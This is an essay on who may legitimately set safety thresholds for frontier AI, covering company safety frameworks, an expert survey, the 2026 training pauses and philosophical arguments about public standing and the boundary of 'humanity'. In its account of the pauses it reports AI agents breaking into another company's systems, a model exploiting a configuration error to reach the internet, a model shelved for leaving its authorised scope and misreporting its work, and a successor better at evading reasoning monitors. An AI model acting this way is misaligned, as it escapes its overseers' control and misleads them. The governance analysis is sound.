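# Public Input on Safety Thresholds for Frontier AI: Its Legitimacy and Who Counts as Humanity

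## What safety thresholds are and who sets them now

A safety threshold for artificial intelligence is a limit set in advance, beyond which a developer may not build or release an AI system, or may do so only with added safeguards. Safety thresholds matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build these systems and mostly set the thresholds themselves. Yet some of the possible harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon designed with AI help, could reach people who never used the product and live far from the country where the company operates. This raises the question of whether the public, or even a body that represents all of humanity, can rightfully set safety thresholds or tell developers to slow down.

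The practice is only a few years old. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that 28 governments agreed at a summit in Britain in 2023 that they needed to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI together. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, a group of companies promised to publish their policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Such a policy, usually called a frontier safety framework, typically covers the dangers the company watches for, the thresholds that trigger a response, and the response itself.

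### Kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement. It is a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

A risk threshold consists of a probability and a severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of economic damage above $500 million.

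A red line prohibits an AI capability or use regardless of the safeguards in place. Western and Chinese scientists proposed several red lines in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One would prohibit any system that can copy or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help.

Schuett and colleagues note that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a capability and the safeguards it requires, while others mean only the capability.

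Any threshold combines the question of how large a risk is with the question of how much risk is acceptable. The first is a matter of fact, even where nobody yet knows the answer, and the second is a matter of value. Risk managers treat these as separate steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which covers the likelihood and consequences of a harm, from risk evaluation, which covers whether to accept it.

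Suppose analysts agree that a new model carries a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack costing $500 million, an expected loss of $5 million a year. People who accept this estimate can still disagree about whether the company should release the model. One may find $5 million small beside the benefit to users. Another may object that the loss would fall on hospitals and banks that never agreed to bear it, and a third may care more about the size of the worst case than about the average. They differ in risk tolerance, the most risk that a person, company or society is willing to accept for a given benefit.

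Whoever sets a capability threshold makes a value judgment that the danger below it is tolerable. This judgment is easy to miss because the threshold looks like a technical specification. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no explicit risk tolerance still defines acceptable risk through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then find it hard to scrutinise that choice.

### Legitimacy and standing

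Legitimacy is a body's right to make a decision for others, whereas perceived legitimacy means only that people accept the decision. A company may be widely trusted and still have no right to expose strangers to a serious danger. A properly constituted regulator may have the right to decide even if it is unpopular. A poll that finds people content with a decision is therefore evidence of perceived legitimacy, but showing that the decision-maker had the right to decide requires a separate argument.

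Standing is a recognised claim to take part in a decision, and it comes in degrees. The weakest form lets a person submit a comment that the decision-maker has to consider. A stronger form gives the person a vote, and the strongest gives them a veto. Saying that the public should "have a say" on AI could mean any of these.

### What the companies have written down

Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks of all twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish one. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Most of the researchers were at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The team scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in older high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

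| Company | Overall score | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators on it | Policy to halt development if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
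| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

All twelve companies score below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, and none states a tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability. Usually the probability is missing. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say how likely such an event would have to be before the company held a model back. xAI names more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and sets no tolerance for loss of control. Meta scores highest because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent for each type of risk.

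The consultation column is the most relevant to public input. Eleven companies score zero on it, and Google DeepMind scores 10% because its framework mentions "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums. No framework describes a process for asking the public, regulators, or anyone else outside the research community and the industry how much risk is acceptable.

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company that consulted people but did not mention it there would score zero on consultation. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The lack of consultation explains little of the low totals, because under the published weights a perfect score on that criterion would raise a company's total by less than one percentage point.

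The frameworks also leave companies considerable room to change their own thresholds. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft but removed them from the final version of August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft thresholds on cyber evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the option of judging their safeguards against those of competitors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. It added that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the United States government to act. This reasoning is understandable for a single firm, but it lets the least careful developer influence the threshold for the rest.

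Inside the companies, executives mostly keep final authority. Only OpenAI and Naver score well for having a board committee explicitly responsible for AI risk. Anthropic has a trust outside its board of directors that provides some oversight.

### What experts think of the arrangement

Few specialists defend letting companies set thresholds alone. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and they published the results in August 2025. The project was a joint effort of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part, and about 127 answered the questions on who should decide.

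The experts disagreed most with the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds, which had the lowest mean in the survey (-1.43). They also disagreed with letting companies decide for now and governments take over later (-1.03). They leaned against governments alone (-0.42) and had no clear view on governments and companies together (-0.03). The experts favoured a panel of stakeholders that includes governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). One likely reason is that they agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

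Respondents agreed most strongly that the process needs input from academic and research institutions (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The general public came last, at 0.66. Respondents still agreed, on average, that the public should be heard, but the survey contained no statement that the public itself should set thresholds. They also supported stakeholder panels, but that statement did not address the difficult questions of how many seats each group would have and whose vote would prevail in a dispute.

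Schuett and colleagues also asked experts how to justify a risk threshold. Expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) had roughly equal, moderate support. The experts were neutral (-0.02) on using people's revealed preferences, meaning the risk that people seem to accept through their behaviour, such as driving a car. Driving habits are weak evidence of what people would accept from an AI developer, and none of the statements on justification concerned asking people directly, so this result doesn't show that the experts were indifferent to public opinion.

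The sample has limits. Nearly two thirds of those who gave their gender were men, and about 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The researchers call the findings suggestive. A parallel consultation on the OECD's AI policy website was open to anyone willing to log in and comment. It drew 45 participants, eight of whom stressed the need for public consultation. A self-selected group that small cannot represent any country's public.

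### What the law leaves to the developer

The law has begun to refer to company frameworks without replacing the judgement in them. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it uses a figure of 10^25 computing operations in training to identify such models. Legislators set this threshold, and a model above it remains legal, but its provider has more duties. The provider can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. It still writes its own framework under the Code, but, as Stelling and colleagues explain, it must supply the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

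California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of models. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because this penalty depends on what a company has promised, a company that promises little is less likely to incur it. The law makes companies with firm commitments more accountable, but it gives outsiders no say in what the companies commit to.

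### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading companies changed their commitments, stopped work and started again, largely at their own discretion. In February Anthropic released the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier version, on which its scores above are based, had committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version moved away from pausing unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the detailed reasoning behind the change and the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, but they also see the change as an example of how freely a developer can revise its framework.

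OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

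In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meanwhile, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

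In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished update to its flagship model, because the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it reported on its own work. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the successor model. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it was the company's first public release to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It also reported that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI released the model with what it described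 as its strongest safeguards yet. Stelling and colleagues had credited the company with a commitment to "halt further development" at critical thresholds. The release is consistent with that commitment if a halt lasts only until the safeguards are adequate, but the commitment's effect then depends on who judges their adequacy, which in this case was OpenAI.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Amodei described the delay as a precaution unconnected with any incident. The company had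 listed on the stock market eleven days earlier, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares rose on the news while criticism from the AI safety community mounted.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes the size of the risk to the choices of those who build AI and of "the societies that govern it", and he has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. For now, however, Anthropic decides how long the pause lasts. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, the company will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to complete a policy framework on the pace of AI development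 by 15 January 2027.

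## Why a risk to everyone might give the public a right to say "slow down"

A company that decides how long to hold back its own models also decides how much danger other people will face, most of whom had no part in the decision. Many find this objectionable, but it takes several further steps to argue that the public has a right to say "slow down", and a critic can reject any one of them.

1. The development of frontier AI exposes every living person to a risk of irreversible harm, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems.
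2. Nobody may expose people to such a risk without their authorisation, or else a justification that they could accept.
3. No body that represents all these people has authorised it.
4. A body that represented them fairly could withhold authorisation.
5. If such a body said "slow down", developers would therefore have to comply, or at least would have to prove that going ahead was justified.

Step 1 concerns the industry as a whole. A single developer may reply that its next model adds little risk because rivals would build something similar anyway. Anthropic used this argument in its framework to defend lowering its safeguards. The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its separate effect, since an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If Parfit is right, the developer's reply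 fails, but "slow down" must also apply to every developer to do much good.

There is a gap between steps 2 and 3, because step 2 allows two ways of justifying the risk and step 3 rules out only one. A developer could admit that nobody authorised the risk and still claim that everyone could accept the reason for it, for instance that AI will cure diseases. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) proposes a test of this kind, under which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The test requires no vote or assembly. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that developers may not judge whether their own justification is good enough. John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) gives the classic reason, which is that people are partial to themselves when they judge their own cases.

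Step 3 is easier to defend. Elected legislatures have passed laws on AI, and the European Union's AI Act leaves the largest models legal. That might count as authorisation on behalf of people in the EU, but hardly on behalf of people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who elected none of those legislators.

Step 5 has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the body has authority, so developers have a reason to obey even when they think it has made a mistake. In the weak version, its decision shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who can still go ahead with a good enough case. The weak version requires less of the body, but it is incomplete unless someone other than the developer can judge the case.

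### Three grounds for requiring authorisation

The most familiar argument for step 2 is that people should have a say in what affects them. Medieval lawyers adopted a Roman maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Dahl stated a modern version of the idea, that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Theorists now usually call this the all-affected principle.

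Recent writers apply Dahl's principle to AI companies. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, objects that a handful of companies and a couple of governments are deciding on behalf of everyone else. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, argues that the public "ought to have some role" in choosing the values that developers train into their models, because the public will live with the consequences. But Dahl was writing about governments, so anyone who extends his principle to a private company has to explain why the company's power is similar enough to a government's.

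A second ground is a right against imposed risk. The argument for it starts from a problem with judging risky acts by their results. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced before an unusually heavy load, knowing that it has a 50% chance of collapse. If only the actual outcome matters and the bridge holds, the engineer acted rightly, but we learn this too late for it to guide the decision. Similarly, the fact that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe does not show that releasing each one was acceptable.

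The usual alternative is to judge a risk by its expected loss, one of the technical meanings of "risk" that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). Hansson rejects expected loss as a test of whether a risk is acceptable because it lets large benefits for some people outweigh a deadly risk to others who gain nothing.

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts instead from each individual's prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. If nothing could override this right, almost no activity would be permissible. Driving, for example, always puts pedestrians at some risk. Hansson argues that the right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic can meet this condition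 because people who impose risks on one another by driving also share the benefits of roads.

Frontier AI has more trouble meeting Hansson's criterion. A farmer in Malawi who never uses a chatbot could still die in a pandemic that someone had designed with AI help, and she imposes no comparable risk on the developer's shareholders. *The perpetual technological cage*, a post by someone who signed a public statement against superintelligence, similarly complains that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. A developer could respond without holding a vote, by making sure the benefits reach the farmer. A serious plan to share medicines and income from AI might go further towards satisfying the criterion than a consultation would.

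Scholars also disagree about whether a risk that never turns into harm wrongs anyone. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* cites work on several sides, including John Oberdiek's *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), which defends a right not to have risk itself imposed on us. Step 2 needs some right of this kind, because a complaint that arises only after a catastrophe is useless if the catastrophe could kill everyone.

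The third ground is freedom from arbitrary power. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to consider the other's interests and opinions. A slave with a kind master is still unfree in this sense, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

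This fits a common complaint about voluntary safety measures. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei had offered outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access to Anthropic. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who replied that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". If Gyges is right, the company's power remains arbitrary in Pettit's sense even while the company behaves well.

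Pettit's concept of domination fits AI risk imperfectly, because it involves a capacity for more or less intentional interference, and a developer that causes an accident is not trying to control anyone's choices. He does count negligence, though, which might cover a company that knowingly releases a system it cannot control. His remedy is also weaker than consent. He argues that power is non-arbitrary only if people can always contest it effectively.

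### Four strengths of standing

The grounds support different amounts of power for a representative body. If the body only has a right to be heard, developers may reject its view without explanation. If it can demand reasons, it can make a developer publish its justification and answer objections. A power to suspend lets it stop a training run or a release for a limited time. A power to set the threshold lets it decide how much risk developers may take.

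None of the three philosophers was writing about safety thresholds for AI, so the table is an interpretation of where their principles lead.

| Standing | A say in what affects you (Dahl) | A right against imposed risk (Hansson) | Freedom from arbitrary power (Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be heard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To demand reasons | Yes | Yes, about who benefits and who bears the risk | Yes |
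| To suspend | Yes, as part of a shared decision | Yes, until the developer shows that the system is equitable and benefits those exposed | Yes, where nothing weaker makes a challenge effective |
| To fix the threshold | Yes, together with everyone else affected | Not by itself | Not by itself, if people can challenge whoever does fix it |

All three grounds support a right to be given reasons, and each gives some support to suspension. Only the all-affected principle leads directly to setting the threshold.

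Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a different scale. Its six levels measure how much decision-making power an authority, such as a company, has handed to a democratic process. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 the process informs the company, which is close to a standing to be heard. At level 2 the process produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance, and at level 3 the company can no longer veto it. At level 4 the company commits to starting a binding process whenever a given condition arises, such as a plan to deploy a new model. At level 5 the democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes.

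The scale has no level for suspension, because it tracks who makes a decision and a suspension only delays one. Level 4 still matters, because a company that chooses when to consult can wait until the model is released, when a power to suspend is useless. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that moving up the levels can be dangerous when participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, because the company may bind itself to a bad decision. But a binding decision can have an expiry date, and they give two years as an example.

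### Nozick's objection

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick criticizes the all-affected principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In one of his cases, four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. In another, an orchestra depends on its conductor, Arturo Toscanini, for its income. If he retires, the musicians will have to look for worse jobs, but the decision is still his. In a third, someone lends a bus to a group for a year. The group comes to rely on it, but this gives them no right to a say in what happens to it when the owner returns.

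Nozick sets aside the decisions that other people have a right to make and the acts that would violate your rights, such as assault and theft. He doubts that any decisions are left in which you have a right to a say merely because they affect you.

One reply is that Nozick sets aside acts that might violate someone's rights, and exposing people to a risk of death from AI is such an act. The suitors, musicians and borrowers in his examples lose something they had hoped to keep or gain, but nobody puts their lives in danger. In an earlier chapter, he asks how small a probability of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation itself. He finds it hard to see how the natural-rights tradition could draw that line in a principled way. If no principle draws the line, a developer cannot assume that its activity is permitted, and some procedure has to settle the matter, though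 Nozick gives no reason to think it should be a worldwide vote.

Another reply is that the cases are persuasive because we already agree whose decision it is. The woman has a right to choose her husband. The dispute here is about whether a company has a similar right to build a system that might kill people. Owning the computers does not settle that, just as owning a car does not give anyone the right to drive it at any speed.

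The objection does defeat the all-affected principle in its broadest form, which narrows what the public can claim. Someone who loses a job because an employer adopts AI is in much the same position as Toscanini's musicians. There may be good reasons to help them, but the loss alone does not give them a right to take part in the developer's decision. A body whose authority rested on the danger to everyone would have a claim over thresholds for catastrophic harm, but would need another basis for deciding AI policy in general.

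### Delay also costs lives

If AI would save lives, slowing it down would also harm people. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people who are ill today would survive if AI developed quickly but die if it developed slowly. They could object that the representative body, like the developer, was deciding about their lives without their permission. According to this objection, slowing down is a choice that can do harm like any other, so step 5 has no reason to place the burden of proof on the developer alone.

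One answer is that disease already exists, whereas developers create a new danger, and creating a danger requires more justification than failing to remove one. This has some force, but a body that orders a halt does more than fail to help, because it stops willing people from helping, as a regulator does when it blocks a useful drug.

Reversibility provides a better answer. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that, when a decision cannot be undone and more information may arrive later, a proper calculation has to count the loss of the option to act on that information. A simplified version fits AI. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a system now would cause a catastrophe with cost *C*. Let *q* be the probability that, if the system is dangerous, a delay would let developers discover this and prevent the catastrophe. If the delay costs *D*, including the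 lives lost while people wait, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *C* > *D*.

With *p* at 2% and *q* at one half, a delay is justified if it does less than a hundredth of the harm the catastrophe would do. *C* is very large for extinction because nobody survives to repair the damage. But if developers learn nothing during the extra time, *q* is zero and no delay is worthwhile, however terrible the catastrophe.

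Amodei makes a similar point about timing. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms above, he thinks *q* used to be close to zero and has risen sharply. This is one executive's judgement, but a body ordering a delay would also have to estimate *q*.

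The reply from reversibility has limits. A patient who dies during the delay cannot be brought back. A lead lost to another country may be hard to recover, which is one reason Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay. The formula also adds up gains and losses across everyone, which Hansson would reject. On his criterion, gravely ill people would be owed their own justification for having to wait.

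Another worry is that a temporary halt could become permanent. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee writing as viemccoy, who supported tools for slowing AI but promised to resist "endless unachievable gates". Setting an end date for a suspension deals with part of this worry. Reversibility therefore supports a power to suspend much better than it supports an indefinite ban, under which the people who are waiting may never get back what they lose.

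### Who decides whether the danger is real

The argument so far assumes step 1, but experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this disagreement as a reason to stop. Soares, as quoted by thezvi, says that some experts give AI a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and others put it above 90%. He argues that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in this way.

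The bridge comparison makes a persuasive case for caution, but it assumes that there are officials with the power to act. A bridge has an owner or public authority with recognised power to close it, as well as engineering standards and a long record of past failures. No authority has comparable power over frontier AI worldwide, and whether one should is still in dispute.

This creates a circular problem, because the representative body has authority over developers only if the danger is real. If the body decides whether the danger is real, it determines the extent of its own power. If the developers decide, they can remove that power by announcing that the danger is small.

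Courts face a similar problem when asked to stop an activity before a trial. Under the House of Lords decision in *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), an English judge asks whether there is a serious question to be tried and whether money could later compensate for the loss, then weighs the harm of stopping against the harm of carrying on. The judge does this without first deciding who is right. Whoever wants the activity stopped normally has to promise to pay compensation if the claim fails. Similarly, the body could suspend development when the danger was credible and irreversible, and leave its size to a fuller inquiry. Developers could reasonably ask who would compensate them, and the patients who had waited, if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

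There is now good evidence that the question is serious, some of it from the industry. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a badly behaved group of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

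These should be treated as admissions only with caution. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, so his warnings may not be against his interest. Most employees also did not sign. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind division. And people could recover from damage to the internet, however expensive, so Amodei's example falls short of irreversible harm to every living person. The evidence is strong enough to justify demanding reasons from developers, and perhaps a short suspension. But setting a threshold would require an estimate of the risk, and experts still disagree widely about that.

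### Whose decision the public statements ask for

The clearest public version of the argument is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October 2025, and Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

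The public and the scientists would therefore each hold a veto. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, describes the proposal as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. This understates the requirement for public agreement, since the public could refuse a system that scientists had found safe. The statement does not specify which public has to agree, how to measure its agreement, or how much would be enough.

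The organisers' own evidence leaves these questions open. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and added, "We did". In a poll the institute had released, 64% of the Americans surveyed thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The poll is evidence of American opinion at one moment. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, and no representative of the other 96% had authorised or refused anything.

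The July 2026 letter from AI company employees is more cautious. thezvi points out that the signatories ask for preparations to slow down but do not demand a slowdown now. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They write that industry, government and "society at large may need the option to buy time", but do not say who would decide to use it.

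Signatories of the letter had different ideas about this. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that decisions about pace should go through democratic processes instead of being left to individual companies, and that the public first needs much more information about what the companies are training. His colleague Dean Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, though that would leave most of the world's population unrepresented in the decision.

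Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, each taken by different actors. First, each company would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the second step "Democratic Coordination", where "democratic" refers to the countries where the companies are based, and the step includes no vote or public consultation.

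Amodei does mention the public in the essay, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. This reverses the order in the argument above, because companies and governments would decide to slow down and the public would then use the time to discuss what AI is for. The public would have standing to be heard, mainly about how the technology is used.

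Amodei gives companies such a large role because he argues, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that passing laws can take time and companies should set standards together in the meantime. In his November essay, he gives legislators more to do. He outlines a law that would include risk assessments, independent audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads these principles as a minimum that legislators could exceed. Such a law would give the decision to elected representatives, but only those of the country that passed it.

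Some elected representatives have used the democratic mandate they hold in their own states to ask AI companies to act first. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called on developers to establish a pacing framework by mutual agreement. The sponsors thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

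## Which living people should count, and how much

The state legislators who asked AI companies to slow down could speak only for their own voters, and the poll behind the Statement on Superintelligence covered only Americans. A body that claimed to speak for humanity would need members from everywhere. Who they should be depends partly on which of at least three meanings of "humanity" the body adopts.

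In one sense, humanity is all the individuals now alive, about 8.3 billion people. A body representing humanity in this sense could choose its members by lottery (sortition), giving everyone the same chance whatever their nationality.

In another sense, humanity is a collection of peoples or states. John Rawls reasons this way in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where the parties who agree on fair principles for the world represent whole peoples. The United Nations General Assembly similarly gives each of its 193 member states one vote. In a deliberation of this kind, each delegate would defend the interests of the people or government that sent them.

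Humanity can also mean the species as a single entity. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea vests rights to the minerals of the deep seabed in "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf. A similar trustee for AI would judge what keeps the species safe without needing to ask anyone's opinion.

These meanings can lead to different thresholds. A 1% chance of killing everyone and the certain death of 83 million people have the same expected number of deaths, so someone who only adds up individual deaths has no reason to prefer either. A trustee for the species would consider the chance of extinction much worse. Delegates of peoples might worry most about a danger to a small nation such as Tuvalu, which has fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, because a whole people could disappear in a disaster that barely changed the world's population.

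Defining humanity as the species fits extinction risk best, but it does not settle who should be the trustee. If the public is to take part, individuals or peoples have to deliberate.

### The boundary problem

The political theorists Fung and Gray point out that many theories of democracy presume a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. The demos is the set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that no demos can settle its own membership by voting, and called this the boundary problem.

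Suppose most Americans oppose a limit on training AI models but most people in the world favour one. The result of a vote would then depend on whether it was restricted to Americans or open to everyone. A preliminary vote to settle who is eligible would not help, since someone would first have to choose who could vote in that one. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve this problem.

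One response is to let every society decide who belongs to its demos. The economist Joseph Schumpeter took this view in 1942, treating democracy as only a method of making decisions. Dahl objected that late eighteenth-century Britain, where one adult in twenty could vote, would then count as a democracy. Song (2012) builds on this objection in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, arguing that democracy also rests on values, above all equality, and that these values can guide the choice of members even though a vote cannot. But theorists who start from democratic values still disagree about which membership rule follows from them.

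### Four rules of membership

Two safety thresholds show how the rules differ. One limits the risk of human extinction. The other limits a model's ability to help attackers disable one country's hospitals, as criminals did in 2021 when they locked computers across Ireland's public health service.

The simplest rule includes everyone whom the decision actually affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this version of the all-affected principle is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides, so nobody can list the members of the deciding body before it has made the decision. For example, if the body forbids a dangerous model, patients who need the model's discoveries wait longer, whereas if it allows the model, people die who would otherwise have lived.

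Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect. His wording in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) is slightly narrower, covering those who "probably will be affected" by some possible decision. The difference matters for unlikely catastrophes. A decision that carries a 2% chance of extinction will probably not kill anyone, so under the narrower wording people get a vote only if exposure to the risk counts as an effect, or if some other possible decision would probably affect them. Goodin thinks either wording leads to a worldwide electorate that votes on everything.

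He adds that including too many people does no harm, because if people vote purely on their interests, those with no interest in a question will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. This is roughly true of very large electorates but much less true of an assembly. If all 8.3 billion people voted on the hospital threshold and everyone outside Ireland tossed a coin, chance would typically produce a gap of about 91,000 votes between the two sides, which Ireland's five million people could easily overcome. But an assembly of 1,000 chosen in proportion to population would have about one Irish member, while the typical gap would be about 32 votes, so the country under attack would have almost no influence on the result.

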